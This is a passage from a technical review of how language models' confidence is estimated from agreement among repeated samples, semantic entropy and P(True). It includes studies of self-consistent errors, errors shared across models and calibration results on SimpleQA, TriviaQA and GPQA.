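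The choice of grouping model can also change the results. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried four on the same TriviaQA questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC of agreement ranged from 0.757 to 0.808, a larger difference than many of those between competing confidence scores. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged only from 0.771 to 0.785.

### Semantic entropy

Agreement uses only the share of samples that match the main answer. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a measure, semantic entropy, that uses the whole distribution. They first add up the probabilities of all the wordings $s$ in a group $c$, given the question $x$, and then compute the entropy over the groups:

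$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94 (using natural logarithms), where lower entropy means less uncertainty. Combining the first two gives groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

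Farquhar and colleagues also use a discrete version that needs only text. It replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in each group, so it starts from the same counts as agreement. In the television example, the six answers fall into groups of four, one and one, which gives an entropy of 0.87. If both of the other samples had named KING-TV, the entropy would have been 0.64, but agreement would still have been 0.67.

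Entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary, while agreement measures the share of them that match a particular answer. If five of six samples name one station and the main answer names another, the entropy is a fairly low 0.45, but the main answer's agreement is only 0.17. Entropy can rank answers, but it isn't a probability, so a researcher would have to convert it to a number between 0 and 1 before measuring calibration.

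Early tests support the idea that models give more varied answers when they are uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten samples for each TriviaQA question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The model gave an average of 1.89 different answers when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the different answers reached 0.79.

In the larger study by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The results showed that sampling answers and grouping them by meaning was a strong method for models of that generation.

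### Answer frequency on SimpleQA

In an early test on harder questions in 2024, Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the models' token probabilities unchanged. They then compared the frequency of the most common answer to each question with its accuracy.

For all four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini), the answers a model gave more often across repeated samples were more often right. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer was roughly equal to its accuracy. In contrast, the confidence that the models stated was consistently too high. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini and o1-mini.

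The paper shows these results as charts and doesn't report an AUROC or a calibration error. String matching may also have made the frequencies look better calibrated than they were, because it counts different wordings of the same answer as separate answers. This lowers the top frequency, which could offset some overconfidence.

### Newer commercial models

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers to each question from five commercial models and used GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning. The questions came from SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects.

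The usual way to measure agreement is to find the most frequent answer and report its share of those same samples. On average, this share overestimates the model's probability of giving that answer, because the answer is the most frequent partly by luck. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more frequent answer's share averages 69% in five samples and still averages 56% in 50.

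The other way splits the samples in half. One half selects the answer, and the other half, $E$, supplies the score:

$$f_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{k \in E}\mathbf{1}(c_k \text{ matches the selected answer}).$$

In the example with two equally likely answers, this estimate averages 50%, which is correct. It can be too low when one answer is slightly more likely than the other, because the first half may select the less likely one.

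The table shows results for SimpleQA. The last three columns are calibration errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement, same samples | Agreement, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

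Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence for four of the five models, but its calibration errors were still large. Mistral Large must often have repeated wrong answers, because its error was above 0.5 even with held-out samples. The wrong labels that Haas and colleagues tried to remove can explain little of this error, because correcting about 3% of the labels would change it by at most 0.03.

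Across the three question sets, held-out agreement had the lowest error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other 3. On Humanity's Last Exam, where no model got more than 21% right, held-out agreement's error ranged from 0.440 to 0.675.

Holding out samples reduced the error in all 15 comparisons, but by 0.02 or less. The difference was about 0.05 on SimpleQA questions where the two leading answers were close. Part of this gain comes from lowering scores that were too high, so the same procedure could increase the error of an underconfident model.

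Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest exception to the general advantage of agreement over stated confidence. On SimpleQA, its agreement averaged 83.5%, far above its accuracy of 48%. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so its stated confidence averaged at most 69%, and it evidently didn't report near-certainty after almost every answer.

Refusals could explain some of that difference. If a model replies "I don't know" in all 50 samples, its agreement is 100%, but a grader that marks replies only as right or wrong would mark that one wrong. Models usually state very low confidence when they refuse, so stated confidence would look better calibrated than agreement. An earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined 35% of SimpleQA questions in 2024. Wang, Xiao and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

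They also don't report AUROC, so their results concern calibration only. Meyer and colleagues report it for two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below the AUROC of the models' stated confidence, though each model made fewer than ten errors.

### Agreement compared with P(True)

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared agreement across ten samples with P(True) on the same questions. The table gives calibration error followed by AUROC. The last column shows the results for agreement when each vote is weighted by confidence.

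| Model | P(True) | Agreement | Weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (SimpleQA) | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.223 / 0.761 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (SimpleQA) | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.186 / 0.755 |
| Qwen3-32B (TriviaQA) | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.166 / 0.707 |
| Qwen3-8B (TriviaQA) | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.299 / 0.704 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (TriviaQA) | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.451 / 0.559 |
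| Llama 3.2 3B (TriviaQA) | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.122 / 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 4B (TriviaQA) | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.362 / 0.653 |

Agreement was better calibrated than P(True) for six of the seven models, though the difference was tiny for Qwen3-8B. It ranked answers better for only four models. The improvement in ranking was large for both commercial models on SimpleQA, but P(True) ranked answers better for three of the five open models on TriviaQA.

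Whether agreement or P(True) works better can depend on model size. From the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 32-billion-parameter one, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.720 to 0.862, while that of agreement fell from 0.780 to 0.741. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) did badly for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. SimpleQA's harder questions may matter more. A model that lacks a fact may accept whatever answer it reads, as the suggestibility hypothesis predicts, while its own samples still disagree. But no model answered both question sets, so the difference could come from either the questions or the models. On BioASQ, the biomedical set, P(True) also ranked Qwen3-32B's answers better than agreement did, with an AUROC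 of 0.801 against 0.727.

Token probabilities are another option for short answers. Sampling estimates the total probability the model gives to an answer across all its wordings, while token probability measures a single wording without sampling noise. Token probability ranked answers better than agreement did for five of the seven models, including both commercial ones.

Agreement among samples matters more for biographies, because token probabilities suit long answers less well. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.771 for facts written by Qwen3-8B and 0.787 for those written by Gemma 3 4B, well above P(True). Its calibration errors, 0.162 and 0.197, were less than half those of P(True). But a true detail that the model seldom mentions gets a low score, because few of the newly sampled biographies support it.

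Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each fact into questions. They ask the model each question three more times and measure the semantic entropy of the answers together with the original fact. They tried this on 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people. Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True).

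### Weighting votes by confidence

Since agreement and P(True) measure different things, a researcher might give more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. If $w_k$ is the P(True) of sample $k$, the weighted score is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}(c_k \text{ matches } c_0)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

On TriviaQA, weighting gave worse calibration and ranking than plain agreement for all five models. The largest loss was for Qwen3-1.7B, whose AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.559. On SimpleQA, weighting raised AUROC by 0.011 for GPT-4.1 and 0.007 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly increased their calibration errors.

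A confidence ceiling alone can't explain the losses. If every sample had the same P(True), the weights would cancel and the score would equal plain agreement, so the weights must have varied in an unhelpful way. Suppose four of six answers match and have a P(True) of 100%, while the other two have 10% each. Plain agreement is 0.67, but the weighted score is 4/4.2, or 0.95. If the model gives its most frequent answer a higher P(True) whether or not that answer is correct, weighting removes the disagreement that would have revealed a mistake.

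The prompt may also have made these weights less informative than the P(True) scores in the table. To get them, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked "Is your answer correct?" right after the model answered, rather than in a fresh prompt containing the answer, so the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may have affected the weights.

### Why more samples help little

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also drew 100 samples for each TriviaQA question from Qwen3-8B. The share of answer pairs with different scores rose from 0.734 with ten samples to 0.832 with 100. Calibration barely improved, although the 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO.

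Some ties occur because the scale is coarse. Ten further samples allow eleven scores, so even if answers were spread evenly across those scores, only about 91% of pairs would differ in score. A hundred further samples allow 101 scores and raise that limit to 99%. They also reduce the standard error of the sampled share, from about 14 percentage points to 5 for an answer with a probability of 70%.

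Other ties occur because the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, and more samples can't remove those. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.999, 100 further samples will all match it about 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. With 100 samples, 16.8% of Qwen3-8B's pairs were still tied. If nearly all of those ties were at a single score, presumably 1, about 41% of its answers had that score.

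Wang, Xiao and colleagues found the same limit for calibration. As they increased the number of samples from 10 to 50, the errors of same-sample and held-out agreement moved towards each other, but not towards zero. With 50 samples, the pooled errors on SimpleQA were 0.323 for same-sample agreement and 0.311 for held-out agreement. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, but the model may repeat it much more often than it is right.

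Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely, so the samples would vary more and some answers that now tie at the maximum could separate, but it also produces more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got their best ranking at a temperature of 0.5, lower than the 1 that Wang and Stengel-Eskin used. But Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models without instruction tuning, so the best setting may be higher for a chat model that nearly always gives the same answer.

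### Choosing a threshold

A usable confidence score needs a threshold that rejects many wrong answers and keeps most right ones. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't directly show whether such a threshold exists. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC can give a rough estimate of the share of each that a threshold would keep.

| AUROC | Wrong answers rejected when keeping 90% of right ones | Wrong answers rejected when keeping 50% of right ones |
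|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 97% |

Agreement among repeated samples had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Suppose a model with this AUROC gets 40 of 100 hard questions right. A threshold that keeps 36 of the 40 right answers also keeps about 38 of the 60 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers rises only from 40% to 49%. A stricter threshold keeps 20 right answers and about 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 66%. Agreement at this level can help users decide which answers to check first, but the accepted answers still need checking.

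Many real agreement scores are exactly 1, so the stricter threshold in this example may not exist. If all the samples agreed for 30% of a model's wrong answers, any threshold that accepted some answers would reject at most 70% of the wrong ones. P(True) has the same problem with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

Farquhar and colleagues tested thresholds more directly by removing the questions with the highest semantic entropy and measuring accuracy on the rest. Averaged over many thresholds and five question sets, accuracy was higher than when they used P(True) or ungrouped entropy to choose which questions to remove.

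An agreement threshold that works for one model may not work for another. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 83.5%, while GPT-5.4's was at most 53%. A threshold of 80% would accept many of Claude's wrong answers but could reject many of GPT-5.4's right ones. To choose a threshold, a researcher needs graded answers from the same model to similar questions.

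## When do repeated samples agree on a wrong answer?

Repeated samples agree on a wrong answer when that answer has most of the model's probability. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 98% when asked for the capital of Australia. Ten samples will all name Sydney about 82% of the time, though the wording may vary from "Sydney" to "The capital is Sydney". Agreement can therefore reach a ceiling too, with right and wrong answers both scoring 100%.

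### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how common these errors are and how well existing methods detect them. They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, a model gave a main answer by greedy decoding and 15 more by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They left out refusals and counted a wrong main answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. With more samples, some of these errors would presumably have shown a little disagreement.

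Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow.

The table shows how well five scores separated Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from each kind of error. Each cell gives the AUROC for self-consistent errors, then for other errors.

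| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.92 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.63 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.80 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
| Probes on two models' activations | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.95 |

The low figures for semantic entropy, which measures how far the samples spread over different meanings, follow almost directly from the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, so no right answer can rank above a self-consistent error. The best a right answer can do is tie. If $z$ is the share of right answers that also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is $z/2$, and a value of 0.46 means that about 92% of right answers had unanimous samples too. (Values slightly above 0.5 are possible, presumably because Tan and colleagues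 drew new samples to compute the entropy.)

The drop in the other scores is more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee it. P(True) became less accurate but still ranked self-consistent errors below right answers more often than not, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.75 on TriviaQA for the four models tested. This is a reason to combine agreement with another kind of score.

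A test set normally contains both kinds of error, so the AUROC of semantic entropy depends on the mix. If a share $s$ of Llama's errors on SciQ were self-consistent, the overall value would be about

$$0.46\,s + 0.88\,(1-s).$$

This gives 0.78 if a quarter of the errors are self-consistent and 0.57 if three-quarters are. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that agreement ranked answers less well for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA. This could be because a larger share of the 32B model's errors are self-consistent, though they didn't measure that share.

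Tan and colleagues address this with a second model, the verifier, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A probe trained on graded answers uses the verifier's activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and the prediction of a probe on the first model. When the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082 across four models and both question sets.

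Much of the gain from a large verifier may come simply from the extra facts it encodes. For answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen's own probe. However, adding a probe on Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, still raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845. The method needs graded answers and access to the verifier's activations, but it takes only one extra pass through the verifier, which uses far less compute than drawing many samples.

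### High agreement on hard questions

Self-consistent errors are the extreme case, in which every sample agrees, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) covers the whole range of agreement. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models the same questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

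The table gives the GPQA results. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the most common answer, and accuracy is how often that answer was correct. The last column is the rank correlation between agreement and correctness.

| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy | Questions with high agreement | Wrong at high agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
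| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, only slightly less often than its answers overall (52%). Keeping only the high-agreement answers from GPT-4.1 mini would have reduced its error rate from 48% to 36%. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini, which correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.6 and 0.7 for models that are right about half the time. On AIME, the correlation was also lower for GPT-4.1 (0.31) than for the mini model (0.52).

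Each participant who compared these two models used the same questions for both, but nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates, and OpenAI could have changed a model between runs. Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples for each. Both models got 48% right, and average agreement was again 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for the mini model. The correlations were much closer than before, at 0.35 and 0.41, and the difference could be due to chance. The rerun supports the finding that GPT-4.1's samples agreed more without being more accurate, but it only weakly supports the claim that agreement predicts errors less well for GPT-4.1 than for the mini model.

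Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding asked 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, drawing 50 samples each time. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and the mini model's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for the mini model, although 48 questions are too few to measure these changes precisely. If the order stays fixed across samples, a model can keep choosing the same answer because of its position. Shuffling the options for every sample would reveal some of this bias.

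Other errors were more stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's repeated samples showed high agreement on a wrong answer for every participant who asked, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. Ding warns that a few of these questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key.

### A preference for one wrong answer

Repeated samples can show high agreement on a wrong answer without influencing each other, if the model is more likely to give that answer than any other. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the remaining 20% spread over others. In a vote among 50 samples, the wrong answer will win about 95% of the time, which makes the vote much less accurate than a single sample.

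*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect in two small models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for a Qwen model and 66% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. So higher average accuracy doesn't show that the majority answer to a given question is more trustworthy than a single sample.

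Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement such preferences can explain. They reanalysed Ding's data, taking each set of 50 samples in which a wrong answer had won. They estimated the model's preferences from other sets of samples for the same question, then simulated independent draws from those preferences. Their main measure reduces to

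$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated sets where a wrong answer wins}}{\text{average agreement in real sets where a wrong answer won}}.$$

If real agreement averaged 80% and simulated agreement 72%, coverage would be 90%. For the GPT-4.1 models, coverage was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, using the same prompt throughout. In those samples, coverage was 100% to 106% on both question sets. They attribute anything above 100% to errors in estimating the preferences.

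The result for the open models is expected because separate requests with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from the same probabilities. The shortfall for the GPT-4.1 models may come from the participants' different prompts, which could make a model prefer different answers in different sets. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary between sets, their simulation more than accounted for the shortfall. They can't rule out a real difference between the model families, because they had no GPT-4.1 data collected with a single prompt. The analysis doesn't explain why a model prefers a wrong answer.

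When GPT-4.1 mini answered the same GPQA question in two sets of samples, its most common answer differed between the sets in 40% of pairs. Among pairs with at least 98% agreement, it differed in 17%. Near-unanimous samples from one prompt therefore don't guarantee that the model will give the same answer to another prompt for the same question.

Rewording a question might reveal some errors that resampling misses, but models can also repeat a wrong answer across different wordings. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They paraphrased the questions, translated them, reordered the options and made seven other kinds of change, then scored how consistent the answers were. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of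 those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

About 90% of all the answers were that consistent, compared with 60% of the wrong ones. The counts imply that 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, versus 34% of the inconsistent ones. Inconsistency was a useful warning sign in this test, but rewording did not expose most of the errors.

### Reasoning switched on and off

A model that reasons before it answers should make fewer careless mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more alike. This is hard to test by comparing different models, because they also differ in size and training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights. The study drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from three mathematics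 benchmarks without answer options (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

Althoubi measured how similar the errors were with a collision index, the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose that the right answer is 12, and that eight samples give 12 twice, 15 four times and 18 twice. Six samples are wrong, so the index is

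$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1}{6 \times 5} = \frac{14}{30} = 0.47.$$

The index would be 1 if all six wrong samples were 15 and 0 if they all differed. It excludes correct samples, so it can be high even when overall agreement is low.

The next table shows the average index and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Each cell gives the value with reasoning, then the value without it.

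| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.49 / 0.30 | 3% / 11% | 3% / 12% |
| AIME | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 17% / 80% | 14% / 79% |
| AMC | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.16 | 6% / 31% | 5% / 31% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.61 | 34% / 47% | 27% / 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 15% / 21% | 11% / 19% |

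Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Each comparison changed only the reasoning mode, so model size and training data can't explain the rise. A fixed preference for certain option positions can't easily explain it either.

The evidence is less precise than ten out of ten suggests. The ten comparisons used only two models, so they aren't fully independent, and four of the confidence intervals include zero. Reasoning also left fewer problems with enough errors to measure, and those may have been the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. To check this, Althoubi looked only at problems where each mode had produced at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median of 0.12.

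The right-hand columns show an opposing effect. Reasoning reduced the average share of problems on which most samples are wrong from 37% to 14%. The similarity of errors matters only on those problems, because the vote is right whenever most samples are right. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples instead of using one captured about a quarter of the possible improvement, both for models that reasoned and for those that didn't. More similar errors therefore did not visibly reduce average accuracy.

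Agreement ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning. Its AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the 8B model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks combined, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 and from 0.89 to 0.83, respectively. This result is tentative because the drop appeared on only three of the five benchmarks taken separately, and combining benchmarks of very different difficulty can affect an AUROC.

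Althoubi also tried giving samples with higher confidence more weight in the vote, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote. In the 1.5% of cases where the weighted and plain votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

### Do these results apply to factual recall?

Repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer to a factual question. Tan and colleagues found this on TriviaQA, and Claude Opus 4.6's overly high agreement on SimpleQA may be another example. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. With five samples, average entropy was very low for both right answers (0.060) and wrong ones (0.115), and the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.58. Unlike Tan and colleagues' study, this one didn't select errors for being consistent. But its questions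 were likely to produce confident errors, so agreement should be better at separating right answers from wrong ones on ordinary trivia.

Ding's figure of 48% probably doesn't apply to everyday factual questions. GPQA is very hard, and on an easier set most high-agreement answers would be right because most answers are right. GPQA is also multiple-choice. If wrong answers were spread randomly over three wrong options, any two would match a third of the time, whereas random guesses at a person's name would almost never match. Agreement on a wrong name is therefore a clearer sign that the model is biased toward that answer.

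Multiple choice also limits how well any confidence score can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates this limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $c$ is the chance of guessing right, the share of questions it knows is $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$, and the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

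The first term covers right answers that the model knows, which a perfect score ranks above every error. The second covers lucky guesses, which no score can separate from unlucky ones better than chance. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of its usable GPQA answers right, where a guess has a 25% chance of being correct. Under these assumptions, it knew only 18% of the answers, and the limit on AUROC is 0.735. Its agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is poor but closer to the limit than it first appears. For short factual answers that are almost impossible to guess, $c$ is near 0 and the limit is near 1.

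Nobody seems to have tested whether reasoning makes factual errors more alike in the same way. On a mathematics problem, reasoning can remove arithmetic slips, which produce many different wrong numbers, but leave a mistaken method, which gives the same wrong number every time. A question about a date may involve few such slips, so the effect could be smaller. According to Althoubi, Li and colleagues found general-knowledge questions on which small models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, but those models had no reasoning mode. Researchers could test this by running Qwen3 with and without reasoning on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, grouping the wrong answers by meaning and comparing the collision index.

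### Is agreement between different models better evidence?

A second model assigns its own probabilities to answers, so it may not repeat an error that the first model always makes. Its agreement is stronger evidence when the two models share fewer errors. Suppose a model gives unanimous samples on each of 100 questions and is right on 70. More samples will leave its accuracy at 70%. Now suppose a second model gives the same answer on 60 of the 70 questions that the first got right. If it also repeats 3 of the 30 errors, 60 of the 63 shared answers are right, or 95%. If it repeats 15 of the errors, 60 of the 75 shared answers are right, or 80%.

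Tan and colleagues report an overlap close to the lower number. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This result is encouraging for factual questions, but it covers one pair of models. Llama was also five times as large as Qwen, so it may have known many of the answers.

Other studies seem to show far more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU and 349 on a harder set with up to ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on MMLU and 42% on the harder set. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

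These percentages are consistent with the 9.6%, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those that Llama got right. For example, if a second model misses half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of that half, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A second answer from another leading model may therefore be less independent than it looks, though it is also more likely to be right.

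Ding found shared errors between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from how often each model generally picks each letter. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar result, with 10 matches out of 15. Claude Opus 4.7 had 6 matches out of 12, which could be chance. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess may reflect only question difficulty, since two models tend to fail on the same hard questions even if they share no misconception.

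When almost every model gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong instead. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option and it was marked wrong. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions are rare, but they make models appear to share more errors than they do.

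On balance, agreement from a different model is better evidence than more samples from the same one, especially for short factual answers that are unlikely to match by chance. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) support this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study of detection methods that tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed, the other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right. Their score adds the variation among the model's own samples to the extra variation found by comparing those samples with other models' samples. This score ranked answers better than the variation among the model's own samples alone.

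*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that methods based on one model's samples were already close to the best that a trained detector could achieve with the same information. Adding a second model raised that limit. To save computation, the paper's method consults the second model only when agreement among the first model's samples gives an uncertain result. Self-consistent errors have the highest agreement, so they may never reach the second model. To catch them, a system would also have to check at least some of the answers on which all the samples agree.

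## Can a model be trained to state the confidence that sampling reveals?

Sampling takes many calls per question. If the model could be trained to state a number that reflects what the samples would show, one call would be enough. Such training has made stated confidence much more informative in small open models. The clearest gains came from methods that used reference answers during training, but these gains often shrank on unfamiliar kinds of question.

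### Gemma 3 4B before training

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026), Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, to state the confidence that sampling reveals. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria in advance, and used 2,000 TriviaQA questions for training and another 1,000 for testing.

Before training, the model got 57.2% of the test questions right but had a ceiling rate of 97.7%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. The entropy of the first token's probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.701.

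Cacioli also trained six linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was right. The main probe, which used the last layer at the end of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.805. The others ranged from 0.619 in the first layer to 0.837 in a middle layer. The activations therefore held information about errors, but this information hardly affected the confidence the model stated. Miao and Ungar had found the same in other models.

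### A filter that removed the doubtful examples

To create the training targets, Cacioli drew ten answers to each question and counted how many were right. The target was 5% confidence if none was right, 15% if one was, and so on up to 95% if all ten were. Each training example paired the question with the model's most common answer and this target.

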